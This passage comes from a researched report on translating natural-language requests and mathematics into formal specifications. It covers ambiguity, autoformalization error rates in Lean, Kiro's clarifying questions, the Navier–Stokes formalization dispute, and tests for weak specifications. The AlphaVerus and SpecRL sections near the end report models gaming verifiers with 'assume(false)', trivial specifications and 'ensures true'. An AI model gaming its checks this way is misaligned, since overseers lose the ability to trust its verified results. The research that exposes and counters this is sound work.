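| Request and grant both at step 1 | Permits | Forbids | Forbids |
| Request at step 1, grant at step 2 | Forbids | Permits | Permits |
| Request at step 1, grant at step 50 | Forbids | Forbids | Permits |

If the user meant the next step, the strict-future formula is too weak, because it accepts a grant at step 50. If the user meant strict future, the next-step formula is too strong. The same-step formula is both too weak and too strong in either case.

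There are more readings than these three. Someone who only wants requests answered would probably accept an immediate grant, which the strict-future formula forbids. The formula G(request → F grant) permits all three runs. Like the strict-future formula, it also lets one grant at step 3 answer separate requests at steps 1 and 2, so it is too weak if each request needs its own grant.

The choice also affects what anyone can enforce. If the grant may come at any later step, no finite log can show a violation, because the grant could still arrive. A gateway monitoring that formula for violations would therefore never block anything. A user who wants prompt service needs to add a deadline, because the English sentence doesn't contain one.

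Using a solver to check the chosen formula for contradictions won't reveal the problem, because a program can satisfy any of these formulas. According to Andresel and colleagues, each reading can be right or wrong depending on unstated assumptions.

### A speed limit in 52 versions

In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, Gregory Conti and John Nelson tested how programmers implement a rule that seems to have only one reading. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, they recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and had 52 programmers work separately on programs to detect speeding and issue mock tickets. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) adds that the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy. The students had two weeks to write the programs, using real data from a Toyota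 Prius and a second dataset of speed limits.

The programs' output ranged from no tickets at all to one ticket for every sensor reading above the limit.

Suppose, for example, that the car reports its speed once a second and travels at 58 miles an hour for one minute where the limit is 55. A program that counts each reading over the limit as an offence issues 60 tickets. A program that counts an unbroken stretch of speeding as one offence issues a single ticket, and a program that allows a tolerance of 5 miles an hour, as many police officers do, issues none.

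The driving data also showed that the car went over the speed limit on hills even when its cruise control was set exactly to the limit, so a program with no tolerance would fine drivers for something they could hardly avoid.

Some of the spread came from the students' instructions, which differed across three groups. One group had to implement "the letter of the law", and its programs tended to issue far more tickets than a police officer would. The experimenters also prepared a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked, and gave some students a spoken briefing on it. The range from no tickets to one per speed reading therefore exaggerates how much programmers with identical instructions would differ. It still shows that the phrase "speed limit" leaves a lot open to interpretation when a machine has to count offences.

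After the experiment, the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that all but one said no, and the exception wanted a back door that exempted her.

Police officers can settle such points case by case. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) argues that automated enforcement requires somebody to make all of these decisions in advance. It recommends keeping a human decision somewhere in any otherwise automatic process. The "ask me" rule in the invoice policy keeps one for large payments.

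### How Kiro turns disagreement into questions

Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, can look for such problems before any code exists. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* describes an optional step that works on requirements in EARS, a restricted form of English with patterns such as "WHEN a user confirms deletion, THE system SHALL…". First, a language model rewrites requirements that are too vague to test, then a model translates the requirements into logic, and finally a solver looks for contradictions and gaps.

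Most ambiguities show up during translation. The model translates the same requirement several times, and its answers vary. A solver then groups together only those translations that behave identically on every possible input, so differences in variable names or word order don't count.

Kiro measures how spread out the translations are with a quantity called semantic entropy. If pᵢ is the share of translations in group i, the usual formula is

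H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Ten translations that all mean the same thing give H = 0. A split of six against four gives 0.97, and ten translations with ten different meanings give 3.32. Kiro compares H with two adjustable thresholds. If H is below the lower threshold, Kiro uses the translation from the largest group. If H is above the upper one, Kiro stops processing the requirement, and someone has to reword it. If H is between the two, the solver finds a situation in which the two largest groups differ, and Kiro turns that situation into a question.

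In one of Kiro's examples, a rule for a property-management website requires the platform to "remove the record" when an owner confirms deletion. Some translations erase the record, and others hide it but keep it for auditors. The developer sees a question about what "remove" means and can answer it without any knowledge of logic. Answer A keeps the requirement as it is (the record is gone), and answer B changes it (the record stays, hidden from users).

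This is a good design for someone who can't read formulas, but it has three weak spots. The first is that entropy only measures whether the model's interpretations vary. If the model reads "more than 5,000 euros" as a limit on each invoice every time, the entropy is zero and the manager gets no question, even if that reading is wrong.

The rewriting stage can also settle a point before anyone asks about it. In the fuller version of the deletion example, one requirement is to remove the record and another is to retain it for audit. The model resolves the conflict by keeping the record. It also adds a rule against deleting a property with active leases, which the original requirements never mentioned. That may be what the owner wants, but somebody should read the rewritten requirements and check.

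Finally, developers can let a language model answer the questions for them. This saves time, and it removes the reason for asking.

### Whether models notice that they should ask

Kiro cites two 2025 studies of unclear requests. Larbi and colleagues made clear programming tasks ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. The share of tasks that models solved at the first attempt fell by 20 to 40%, and 60 to 90% of the code that was still syntactically valid did the wrong thing. Yang and colleagues found that models silently fill in requirements that a prompt leaves out. Prompts with such gaps were about twice as likely to give worse results when the model or wording changed, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20%. A model that happens to fill a gap correctly may therefore stop doing so when its supplier updates it.

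Those results show what guessing costs. A model can only ask a useful question if it notices that it is guessing, and an October 2026 experiment on mathematics tested this more directly. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, had experts compare textbook statements with Lean versions of them, phrase by phrase. The experts marked each pair of phrases as faithful or unfaithful. When the surrounding text was missing, they could also choose "undecidable", meaning that reasonable readings of the source would lead to different verdicts. (Logicians use the same word for questions that no algorithm can answer, which is a separate idea.)

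A theorem from a linear algebra textbook shows why the label is useful. It is about a vector space V, but its statement doesn't specify whether V is over the real or the complex numbers. Much earlier, the book explains that its results hold over both. A Lean version in ProofNet, a well-known collection curated by experts, covered only the complex numbers, and other experts later judged it unfaithful and corrected it. Someone who sees only the theorem can't tell which version is right.

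Feng and colleagues prepared 146 items without the surrounding text. Of these, 85 were undecidable and 61 could still be judged. An item counted as unfaithful if it contained any definite error, and as undecidable if it contained none but had at least one undecidable link. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, recognised only 28.2% of the undecidable items, calling 46.3% unfaithful and 25.5% faithful.

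Astra could judge either reading once it was stated, but otherwise it usually chose one without flagging the ambiguity. When the researchers supplied text that fixed the meaning, it gave the right verdict on both the faithful and the unfaithful version in 96.9% of cases. For 52 of the 85 items, it judged both versions correctly with this text but gave a definite verdict in all three attempts without it.

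The 25.5% is the worrying figure for someone approving a specification, because an incorrect "faithful" lets the translator's guess through as if the source supported it, while an incorrect "unfaithful" at least prompts a second look. The result comes from mathematics, and business rules may be easier or harder. Still, it suggests that asking a model "is this request clear?" is a poor test. Presenting the model with two rival readings, as Kiro does with its solver, probably makes better use of its abilities.

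### What the questions cost

Asking the user about every possible ambiguity isn't practical. At the rate found in Massey and colleagues' study, one reader would raise more than 30 questions about a 100-line policy, and a second reader would raise many that the first reader didn't.

Guessing also becomes less reliable as the number of ambiguities grows. Suppose a request contains ten harmful ambiguities with two readings each, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible specifications. The user can identify the right one by answering ten questions. If a translator guesses instead, and each guess independently has a 90% chance of being right, it gets all ten right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

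The effort required therefore depends on how well a tool or reviewer removes questions that don't matter, such as those about harmless ambiguities or readings that differ only in situations that never arise. To keep Kiro's solver from raising questions about impossible cases, such as an order cancelled before it is submitted, a model supplies background facts about the subject, and Kiro keeps the ones that turn up often enough in repeated attempts. Kiro calls such unwritten knowledge the "dark matter" of requirements and says that capturing it still needs the most work. A wrong background fact can also suppress a question that the user needed to see.

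In the invoice example, two questions are enough to settle what the spending limit applies to. The first is whether the agent should ask before paying one supplier three invoices of 2,000 euros due on the same Friday. If not, the limit applies to each invoice. If so, the second question is whether the agent should also ask when the three invoices come from three different suppliers. The office manager would answer yes and then no, so the limit applies to the total for each supplier. The request can then become "Ask me before paying any one supplier more than 5,000 euros in total on the same Friday".

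A careful reader might also query "every Friday", because 25 December 2026 is a Friday and the office will presumably be closed.

The other two flaws would not come up, because the reversed date comparison appears only in the formula and every reading of the request allows the duplicate payment. Kiro does ask users to confirm some behaviour that their requirements permit, which could include paying the same invoice twice. That would take some luck, because the software would have to generate such a case and the model that filters the cases would have to rate it as surprising.

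## How often machine translation into formal language is wrong

Translation errors are easier to count than ambiguities, because a clear request has only one meaning to compare the formula with. Researchers have mostly counted them in mathematics, where textbooks supply carefully worded statements and Lean supplies a formal language. A theorem's formal statement is the specification that its proof must meet. If that statement claims less than the textbook does, Lean will accept a proof of the weaker claim.

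In results published in 2026, the share of failed translations ranges from a few per cent to 97%. Differences between models and between subjects explain much of this range. The rest comes from how researchers decide whether a translation is right, and every method they use is sometimes wrong.

### Ways of judging a translation

The easiest test to run is whether the formal text compiles, which means that every name is defined and every operation is applied to the right kind of object in Lean. *ShadowBench* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared several tests with expert judgements of theorems that AI agents had translated. The compilation result matched the experts' judgement on only 17.8% of the translations.

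A stricter test compares the machine's translation with a correct formal version that an expert has already written. Software tries to prove that each version implies the other. Any two theorems imply each other trivially, since a proof of one can ignore the other, so the software has to check that each proof really uses the statement it starts from. The software also has limited time, so the two versions may mean the same thing even when it finds no proof.

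BEq+, a tool of this kind, agreed with the experts on 80.6% of Han and colleagues' translations. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested a related tool on pairs of translations of the same statement. Judge models, which are language models asked whether a formula matches the text, had already accepted these translations. The tool proved equivalence for all 46 pairs that used the same formal encoding, but for only 67 of the 137 pairs that used different ones.

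Han and colleagues get round this by splitting the intended theorem into smaller theorems, which they call shadows. Suppose the theorem is that every number of a certain kind is even and greater than 10. One shadow is that every such number is even, and the other is that every such number is greater than 10. If S₁ to Sₙ are the shadows and T is the machine's translation, then T passes if

T ⇒ Sᵢ for every i, and S₁ ∧ … ∧ Sₙ ⇒ T.

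A translation that leaves out "even" is too weak and fails the first condition, while one that adds "and less than 100" is too strong and fails the second. The test's results matched the experts' judgments 98.8% of the time, and preparing the test took about ten minutes per theorem.

All of these comparisons require a correct formal version, so they are useful for evaluating models but don't help someone with a new request. Executable tests, which don't need a formal reference, check whether a specification accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones, but they miss any fault that appears only on untested examples.

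The remaining method is to read the two texts and compare them. Experts do this best, but they don't always agree. In one random sample, pairs of reviewers in Zhang and colleagues' study agreed on 76 to 91% of the translations. They agreed on 70 to 75% of the translations that a judge model had rejected, which tend to be harder cases. Checks in Lean later showed that the majority of reviewers had approved at least three wrong translations, including one that dropped the condition a ≤ b, without which the statement is false.

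Judge models are far cheaper than experts, but their accuracy depends on the material. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) tested CriticLean, a model trained to judge these translations. Its larger version was right about 86% of the time on an established test set, but only 75% on statements from graduate textbooks. GPT-5.2, with a prompt tuned for the task, was right on 80% of the same textbook statements.

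### 227 textbook statements

Zhang and colleagues' study is the most useful of these for judging error rates, because they compared their judge models' verdicts with people's and then checked how many of the rejections were real errors. They took 227 statements from four university textbooks on algebra, topology, and real and complex analysis. Each system translated the statements into Lean without proving them. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two judge models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

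The strongest of the eight systems in the main comparison was an agent built on GPT-5.2. It could get a draft from a specialised model, search Lean's mathematical library and read Lean's error messages. It produced 198 translations that compiled (87.2%), but the judges accepted only 131 (57.7%).

Three reviewers, who didn't know the judges' verdicts, then examined all 67 rejected translations. By majority vote, they found 54 wrong and 13 faithful. An expert also checked a sample of 70 accepted translations and found that 67 were right. If that rate holds for all 131 accepted translations, the judges missed about six errors. So the agent probably got around 60 of its 198 compiling translations wrong, or 30%.

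One of the errors was in translating the textbook statement that any nonempty set of square matrices closed under multiplication and inverses contains the identity matrix. The Lean version looks the same, but Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies every condition in the Lean version without containing the identity. Gemini and one of the three human reviewers each gave this translation 10 out of 10.

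Zhang and colleagues also checked the judges on translations of 60 randomly chosen statements by Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic. One output was missing. For the other 59, the judges' combined verdict matched the human majority in 54 cases (91.5%). Of the 46 translations the judges accepted, 2 were unfaithful, and of the 13 they rejected, 3 were faithful.

Access to error messages explains many of the agent's mistakes. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges accepted 45 of them. When it could read Lean's error messages and try again, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. But the number that compiled and still failed the judges also rose, from 9 to 76. Unlike a translation that doesn't compile, one of those 76 could easily mislead a hurried approver.

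Repeated repair seems to make this worse. For the versions of the agent that received error messages, the judges accepted 83% of the results that took one or two steps, but only 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24. Hard statements need more steps, so the repairs may not have caused all of those failures. Still, many failed attempts are a good reason to check a specification more closely, and software can easily record them.

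### When the judge errs more often than the translator

In October 2026 Zhang and colleagues gave the same statements to two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model had one attempt per statement and no tools. 94.3% of GPT-6 Astra's translations compiled, as did 96.0% of Claude Opus 5.5's. This time GPT-5.2 was the only judge, and it accepted 83.3% of each model's translations, compared with 20.7% of its own single attempts.

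That left 54 rejected translations, 25 from Astra and 29 from Opus. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed each one with access to Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol then checked the review. Only 4 turned out to be translation errors, one by Astra and three by Opus. The reviewers attributed 32 rejections to mistakes by the judge, 11 to faults in the textbook statements, and 7 to one or the other.

Opus was reviewing some of its own work here, which is a weakness of the review. The two-stage review found 47 of 57 errors when tested on rejections that people had already labelled, so it may have missed some among the 54 as well. But part of the result doesn't depend on any reviewer. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 gave different grades to two translations of the same statement that Lean can prove equivalent. In another case, it gave 10 to one model's translation and 2 to an almost identical one.

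Let e be the share of compiling translations that are wrong, f the share of correct translations that the judge rejects, and m the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f].

Suppose the judge makes both kinds of mistake 10% of the time. For 1,000 translations that compile:

| | Weaker translator | Stronger translator |
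|---|---|---|
| Wrong translations | 300 | 10 |
| Wrong and rejected | 270 | 9 |
| Correct but rejected | 70 | 99 |
| Rejections that are real errors | 79% | 8% |
| Wrong but accepted | 30 | 1 |

The judge is equally accurate in both columns, but as the translator improves, almost all of the judge's rejections become false alarms. Somebody who keeps rewriting a correct specification until an older model accepts it wastes effort and could introduce an error.

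The four errors don't give the newer models' true error rate, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. If 3 in 70 of those were wrong, as for the earlier agent, each model would have about eight more errors, for a total of around 5% of the 227 statements. The real figure could be lower, since better translators make fewer errors for a judge to miss, or higher, if the newer models' mistakes are too subtle for GPT-5.2 to detect. Both models may also have been trained on these textbooks, which would make their error rates lower here than on unfamiliar material.

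Even with those doubts, this is a large improvement on the earlier agent's 30%. The newest models rarely mistranslate a university-level statement when the text is clear, but Zhang and colleagues flagged 18 of the 227 textbook statements (8%) as false as written or missing context. Among the newer models' rejections, the reviewers blamed the textbook statement almost three times as often as the translation. This fits Feng and colleagues' finding that Astra could judge either reading of an ambiguous statement but seldom noticed that there were two.

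### Harder mathematics and other formal languages

Scores on other material are much lower. Patel and colleagues drew about 52,000 items from 103 graduate textbooks, and Han and colleagues used theorems at postgraduate and research level. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) had models specify 164 short programs in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) tested models on TLA+, a language for specifying systems with many parts running at once. Amazon has used TLA+ since 2011 to check the design of its cloud services.

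| Material | Study and date | Models | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate theorems, examples and exercises | Patel and colleagues, May 2026 | ReForm 8B (best) | 9.8% |
| Graduate definitions | Patel and colleagues, May 2026 | gpt-oss-120b (best) | 16.7% |
| Graduate items that depend on the most earlier concepts | Patel and colleagues, May 2026 | Best model tested | 2.6% |
| Postgraduate and research theorems, with proofs | Han and colleagues, August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 with Lean tools (best) | 11.2% |
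| Specifications of short programs | Yang and colleagues, 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview (best); DeepSeek-V3.1 (worst) | 28.05%; 1.22% |
| TLA+ specifications | Bisharat and colleagues, June 2026 | 25 open-weight models, best prompting style | 8.6% |

Subtracting these figures from 100 doesn't give a mistranslation rate, because for most of them the remainder includes other kinds of failure, such as the many translations that didn't compile. Only 19% of ReForm's translations compiled, and the judge considered about half of those faithful. The judge was CriticLean, whose accuracy of 75 to 80%, mentioned above, means it can measure a success rate of 10% only roughly. Patel and colleagues tested small specialist models and OpenAI's open-weight ones, so their results don't show how Astra or Opus 5.5 would perform. The introduction to *MathAtlas* also gives slightly higher best scores than those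 above, 10.5% for statements and 20.3% for definitions.

Proof difficulty lowers some of the other scores. Han and colleagues' agents had to prove each theorem as well as state it. Yang and colleagues first had a model prove that a specification accepts every correct example, with about 756 examples per program. The specification then had to reject ten wrong outputs from deliberately damaged copies of the program. But only 30.49% of the specifications that experts had written and cross-checked passed the first test with the best available prover. Gemini's 28.05% on the full test looks much less alarming by comparison. Gemini's specifications may have been nearly as good as the experts', or they may only have been easier to prove things about.

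The TLA+ figure is the hardest to interpret. All the successes came from one of four prompting styles, and Bisharat and colleagues attribute the other three styles' failure to technical errors, such as conflicting directories and missing modules. In addition, a specification counts as a success if a program called a model checker finds no violation of the properties listed with it, so it can succeed without describing the system the user asked for.

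So the low scores don't contradict the good results on university textbooks, but they suggest that we shouldn't assume those results hold for a new formal language or for a subject where the necessary concepts have no formal definitions yet. None of these benchmarks tests access policies in a language such as Cedar. The sentences describing such policies are simpler than in a mathematics textbook but much less carefully worded.

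### Errors hidden in definitions

A formal statement can look right and still be wrong because of the definitions it relies on. For example, a policy rule that permits payment of an invoice "when due" depends on how "due" is defined elsewhere.

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *MechAlign*, give an example from OpenAI's collection of AI-written mathematics. One manuscript claims that a certain kind of two-dimensional geometric object exists. The main Lean theorem consists of a single name, `MainStatement`, whose definition relies on further definitions. None of the definitions requires the object to be two-dimensional, so the formal version is too weak. OpenAI acknowledges this in its notes. But when the researchers gave Astra access to the whole Lean project and asked it to compare the project with the manuscript's claim, it reported that the two agreed.

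The project contains 4,550 definitions and theorems, but only 24 of them affect what the main theorem means. Shen and colleagues wrote a tool that extracts those 24, so reviewers have far less to check. They looked at 201 main results from 173 projects in the same collection but haven't yet had people confirm the findings, so there is no error rate to report.

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a larger failure at Meta. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 45,000 definitions and theorems that compiled. Meta's paper gave a success rate of 56% for one of the books, but Jack McCarthy examined that book's translations and couldn't find one without a fatal error. Another reader reported that the part of the algebraic geometry text that Meta had proved was already in Lean's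 library. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness mainly with other AI models.

### Contracts that copy a program's mistakes

Many tools write a specification after the program exists, and give the model both the request and the code. If the code is wrong, the specification can describe the buggy behaviour. Suppose a function is meant to return the largest number in a list but skips the first item. A model that reads the code may write the condition "the result is the largest number from the second item onwards", which the program meets despite the bug.

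Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured how often models write unfaithful specifications for C programs. They collected 903 faulty solutions to programming-contest problems and asked three models to write a contract for each, stating conditions on the inputs and outputs of the main function. The models saw the problem description and the code but were not told that the code was wrong. A verifier then checked the code against the contract. Because all the programs were faulty, a faithful contract should make verification fail.

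| October 2026, thinking mode off | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful contract, fault exposed | 235 (26.0%) | 222 (24.6%) | 219 (24.3%) |
| Faulty program passed: contract copied the fault | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Faulty program passed: contract too weak | 6 | 35 | 33 |
| Verification failed, but the contract was wrong | 156 | 103 | 109 |
| Not classified | 303 | 82 | 116 |

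The remaining contracts had syntax errors. Wang and colleagues classified the rest, which had no syntax errors, by running them on contest test cases, a method that agreed only moderately with people's classifications. The method couldn't classify many of GPT-5.5's contracts because they were so elaborate, and some of these may well have been faithful, so GPT-5.5's true success rate is probably higher than 26%.

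The models let 185 faulty programs through, and in 111 of these cases the contract had copied the fault from the code. A copied fault makes a contract too weak, because it permits the faulty output, and often too strong, because it forbids the correct one. It also makes a successful proof misleading. For correct programs, the verifier approved 22.7% of the contracts that models wrote from the code alone, but 18.5% when the models also had the problem description. A tool that rewards contracts for passing verification would therefore tend to favour contracts based on the code rather than the request.

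When the models could revise their contracts in response to the verifier's messages, the total number of faithful contracts rose, but GPT-5.5's count peaked after one round and then fell. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 couldn't tell when a contract was already right and kept adjusting it towards the faulty code.

Greenlight, the AWS service that drafts policies partly from logs of past tool calls, could have a similar weakness. If an agent has been paying some invoices twice for months, duplicate payments will look normal in the logs. Drafting the rules from the request and using the logs only to test them would reduce that risk.

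### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The most prominent argument over faithfulness concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, presented a solution by an internal AI system, both as a written proof and as a Lean development.

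The Lean theorem is that, for any positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth outside force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for all time. Lean has checked the proof, so the result is established. A month later, Bastounis and colleagues argued that the Lean development doesn't correspond to the written proof.

The Lean version differs from the written proof in two documented places. The first is an estimate that limits how large a solution and its derivatives (rates of change, rates of change of those, and so on) can be. To control m derivatives of the solution, the written proof needs m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the Lean version needs m + 5, so the Lean estimate is weaker. The second is a bound on the effect of pressure. The Lean version has an extra term for how quickly the velocity changes from place to place, and it proves the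 bound with a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues use a much smaller example to explain how this can happen. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. They gave Astra an incorrect proof that p(x) is never negative when x ≥ −1. It used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct one is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for the argument in Lean, Astra returned a valid proof that used the correct factors. This proved the theorem, but the original argument was still wrong.

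A system that keeps revising until Lean accepts the result has many chances to repair or replace steps in this way. Bastounis and colleagues rightly conclude that the Lean check can't establish that OpenAI's written proof is correct, so the written proof needs the same peer review as any other. They don't claim that it contains an error.

OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* describes the repository as containing formalizations of "the results presented in" the two papers, which may mean only the theorems. If so, proving the same theorem by a different route is consistent with that description.

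For someone approving a specification, the two mismatches are less worrying than the paper's title suggests, because both are in intermediate steps of the proof. The weaker estimates were evidently strong enough for the rest of the Lean proof, or Lean would have rejected it. The specification here is the theorem's statement, so an approver needs to check whether that statement and its definitions match the problem mathematicians wanted solved. But for a mathematician who hopes to learn from the written argument, the steps matter as much as the conclusion.

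Bastounis and colleagues show Astra confirming each of the mismatches in about three minutes, after being told which estimate to compare. Astra missed the omission in Shen and colleagues' geometric object when it had a whole project to review. Two examples don't prove much, but they suggest asking a judge model about one clause at a time.

### What the impossibility theorem covers

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can resolve ambiguity in general. Their main example is a textbook that lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients. For one of these polynomials, p, the author defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

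The remark uses only school algebra, but it makes sense only if n exists. For p = x₁ + x₂ − n, no such n exists, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 always solve the equation. A faithful translator would have to notice this and refuse to translate. With at least nine x variables, no algorithm can tell for every polynomial on such a list whether n exists. Even an imaginary algorithm that could solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program eventually stops, could not do this. Other constructions make the problem harder still, beyond any fixed level of such imaginary help.

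The theorem means that no translator can give an answer for every possible text and always be right. It doesn't mean that translators must fail often, or on any sentence that somebody is likely to write. Similarly, no algorithm solves the halting problem, yet tools like Dafny routinely prove that particular programs stop. A translator can also answer "I can't tell" and ask, without contradicting the theorem. The limit applies to any fixed procedure, including one followed by a human translator.

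In the polynomial example, the author's meaning is clear, and the difficulty is in finding out whether the thing described exists. Ambiguous requests usually have a different problem, which is that the meaning itself is unclear. Asking the manager would reveal what "more than 5,000 euros" meant, but more computing power would not.

The example does show a practical danger, though, because the function in Lean's library for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function compiles, sets r to 1 without warning and proves the algebra. The matrix error in Zhang and colleagues' study had the same cause, since the library gave a value of zero to an inverse that didn't exist.

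Business software also has default values. Suppose the office manager's accounting system stores a missing due date as day zero. Even with the comparison in Rule 1 corrected, the gateway would treat every invoice without a due date as long overdue and permit its payment the next Friday.

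## Automatic tests for empty, contradictory or weak specifications

Some specifications are wrong whatever the user meant. A payment policy that refuses every payment and a condition that every program meets are both useless. Software can look for such faults without consulting the user or translating the request a second time. A solver is enough to find contradictions and conditions that never apply. Searching for a trivial program that meets the specification also requires a language model and a verifier. The most demanding check tests the specification against deliberately damaged versions of a correct program, which someone must supply first.

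A small example from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, suits all of these tests. A function takes a list of natural numbers and returns the largest, or −1 if the list is empty. A weak Dafny specification for it reads:

```
requires a.Length > 0
ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> m >= a[k]
```

The `requires` line limits the specification to lists with at least one number. Under the `ensures` line, the result, m, must be at least as large as every number in the list. This specification is too weak in two ways, although it looks like a definition of the largest number.

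### Contradiction

A specification is contradictory if nothing can satisfy it. A solver tests for this by searching for an input and an output that together meet every condition. The list [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] and the result 5 meet them all, so the example specification passes.

A single pair is weak evidence, though. The sorting specification with < in place of ≤ would also pass, because it fails only on lists that contain the same number twice. To catch this error, the solver has to check that every permitted input has at least one acceptable output. This check is harder to do automatically, and the solver may run out of time.

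In *Expecto*, Lee and Heo (2026) measured how much the simple version of this test helps. In their system, a language model outlines a specification and then fills in the details one definition at a time, while a solver checks each addition. If there are no examples of correct behaviour to compare with, the solver checks that at least one input–output pair satisfies the specification and at least one violates it. One draft fails this check because it starts a count at 0 instead of 1, so it needs the number of divisors of 0, which its definitions don't give.

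| Checks during drafting | Correct specifications, 164 short tasks | Correct specifications, 127 harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and types only | 85 | 35 |
| Also contradiction and triviality | 93 | 40 |
| Also three correct input–output examples | 103 | 59 |

Lee and Heo count a specification as correct if it accepts all the correct outputs and rejects more than half of a set of mismatched ones, so some specifications they count as correct may still be too weak. The logical checks clearly help and need almost no resources, but on the harder tasks they added 5 correct specifications, while three examples added 19. Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, also conclude that good tests would greatly improve reliability. None of the 24 models they tried formalized all 40 tasks correctly.

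### Vacuity

A specification holds vacuously if it holds for a reason unrelated to its purpose. The term comes from model checking, where software explores every state that a model of a system can reach. Suppose a designer checks that every request to a printer eventually gets a grant, G(request → F grant). If a mistake in the model prevents any request from arriving, the model checker reports success because there are no requests to grant. The usual test is to replace part of the formula with something that should make the check fail, such as "false" in place of "F grant", and run the check again. If the system still passes, that part of the formula had no effect on the result.

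At the extremes, a specification with `requires false` covers no inputs, so every program meets it, and one with `ensures true` allows any output. The example is neither extreme, since deleting its `ensures` line would change which outputs it accepts. But a solver searching for an input that makes every output acceptable finds the empty list. The `requires` line excludes that list, so the function could return 99 for it and still meet the specification.

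This alert indicates a fault, because the function should return −1 for an empty list. Such alerts don't always indicate one, because programmers often exclude inputs on purpose.

### Searching for a trivial program

A specification is also suspect if a program can satisfy it without doing the intended task. In the example, a program can return the sum of the list. None of the numbers is negative, so the sum is at least as large as each of them. For [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the program returns 14.

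*Breaking the Myth* (Zhang, Wang and Zhai, 2025) describes a machine-written condition with the same weakness. The method was meant to turn text into a tooltip for a web page, replacing characters such as "<" with safe codes. The condition required only that the result exist and contain the original text, so a program that returned its input unchanged would pass.

Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024), in *AlphaVerus*, automated the search for such programs. Their system translates Dafny programs into Verus, a language for verified programs in Rust. For each one, a language model writes many candidate translations, specification included, and repairs the promising ones using the verifier's error messages. A candidate that verifies then has to pass three filters:

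- A text search rejects code that defeats the verifier, such as `assume(false)`, which makes it accept anything that follows.
- A judge model compares the translation with the original program.
- An exploit model receives the specification and tries to satisfy it with something very simple, such as returning an empty array. It makes 32 attempts, and if any of them verifies, the system discards the translation.

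Successful exploits become examples for the exploit model in later rounds. The system started with 562 programs and ended with 579 successful exploits and 247 translations that passed every filter.

The exploit model is good at finding specifications that describe the elements of an array but omit its length. If it fails in 32 attempts, that is only weak evidence that the specification is adequate, because another attempt might have succeeded. The test can also wrongly flag a specification as weak when the correct program really is trivial.

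### Why a reward for verified code weakens specifications

Aggarwal and colleagues also ran their system on 100 programs without the filters. At first, only one translation used `assume(false)`. But the system puts verified translations into later prompts as examples, so the model copied the trick until it was using it everywhere. When the researchers blocked it, the model produced trivial specifications instead, or used rarer debugging features, such as one that permits infinite loops.

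Let B be the set of a program's behaviours and P, as before, the set that the specification permits. A verifier checks that B ⊆ P. If so, B is also a subset of every set that contains P, so a program that satisfies a specification also satisfies any weaker one. Weakening a specification often makes a failed proof succeed, because there is less to prove. Any method that rewards or reuses verified results therefore favours weak specifications unless something else counts against them.

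Huang and colleagues trained small models using a score of up to 1: 0.05 for producing usable Dafny text, 0.15 if it compiles, 0.30 if it verifies, and up to 0.50 for the share of known wrong outputs that the specification rejects. Under this scheme, the trivial specification `ensures true` scores 0.50, while a careful specification that fails to verify scores 0.20. They therefore gave zero to any answer containing `ensures true` or `requires false`.

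They also trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters with parts of the score removed. With the full score, its specifications rejected 22.2% of the wrong outputs. This fell to 19.1% without the reward for rejecting wrong outputs. It rose to 29.4% without the reward for verification, but fewer of the programs verified than before training. A specification that rejects everything would also reject every wrong output, so this measure is useful only together with a check that the specification accepts the right ones.

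### Rejecting damaged programs

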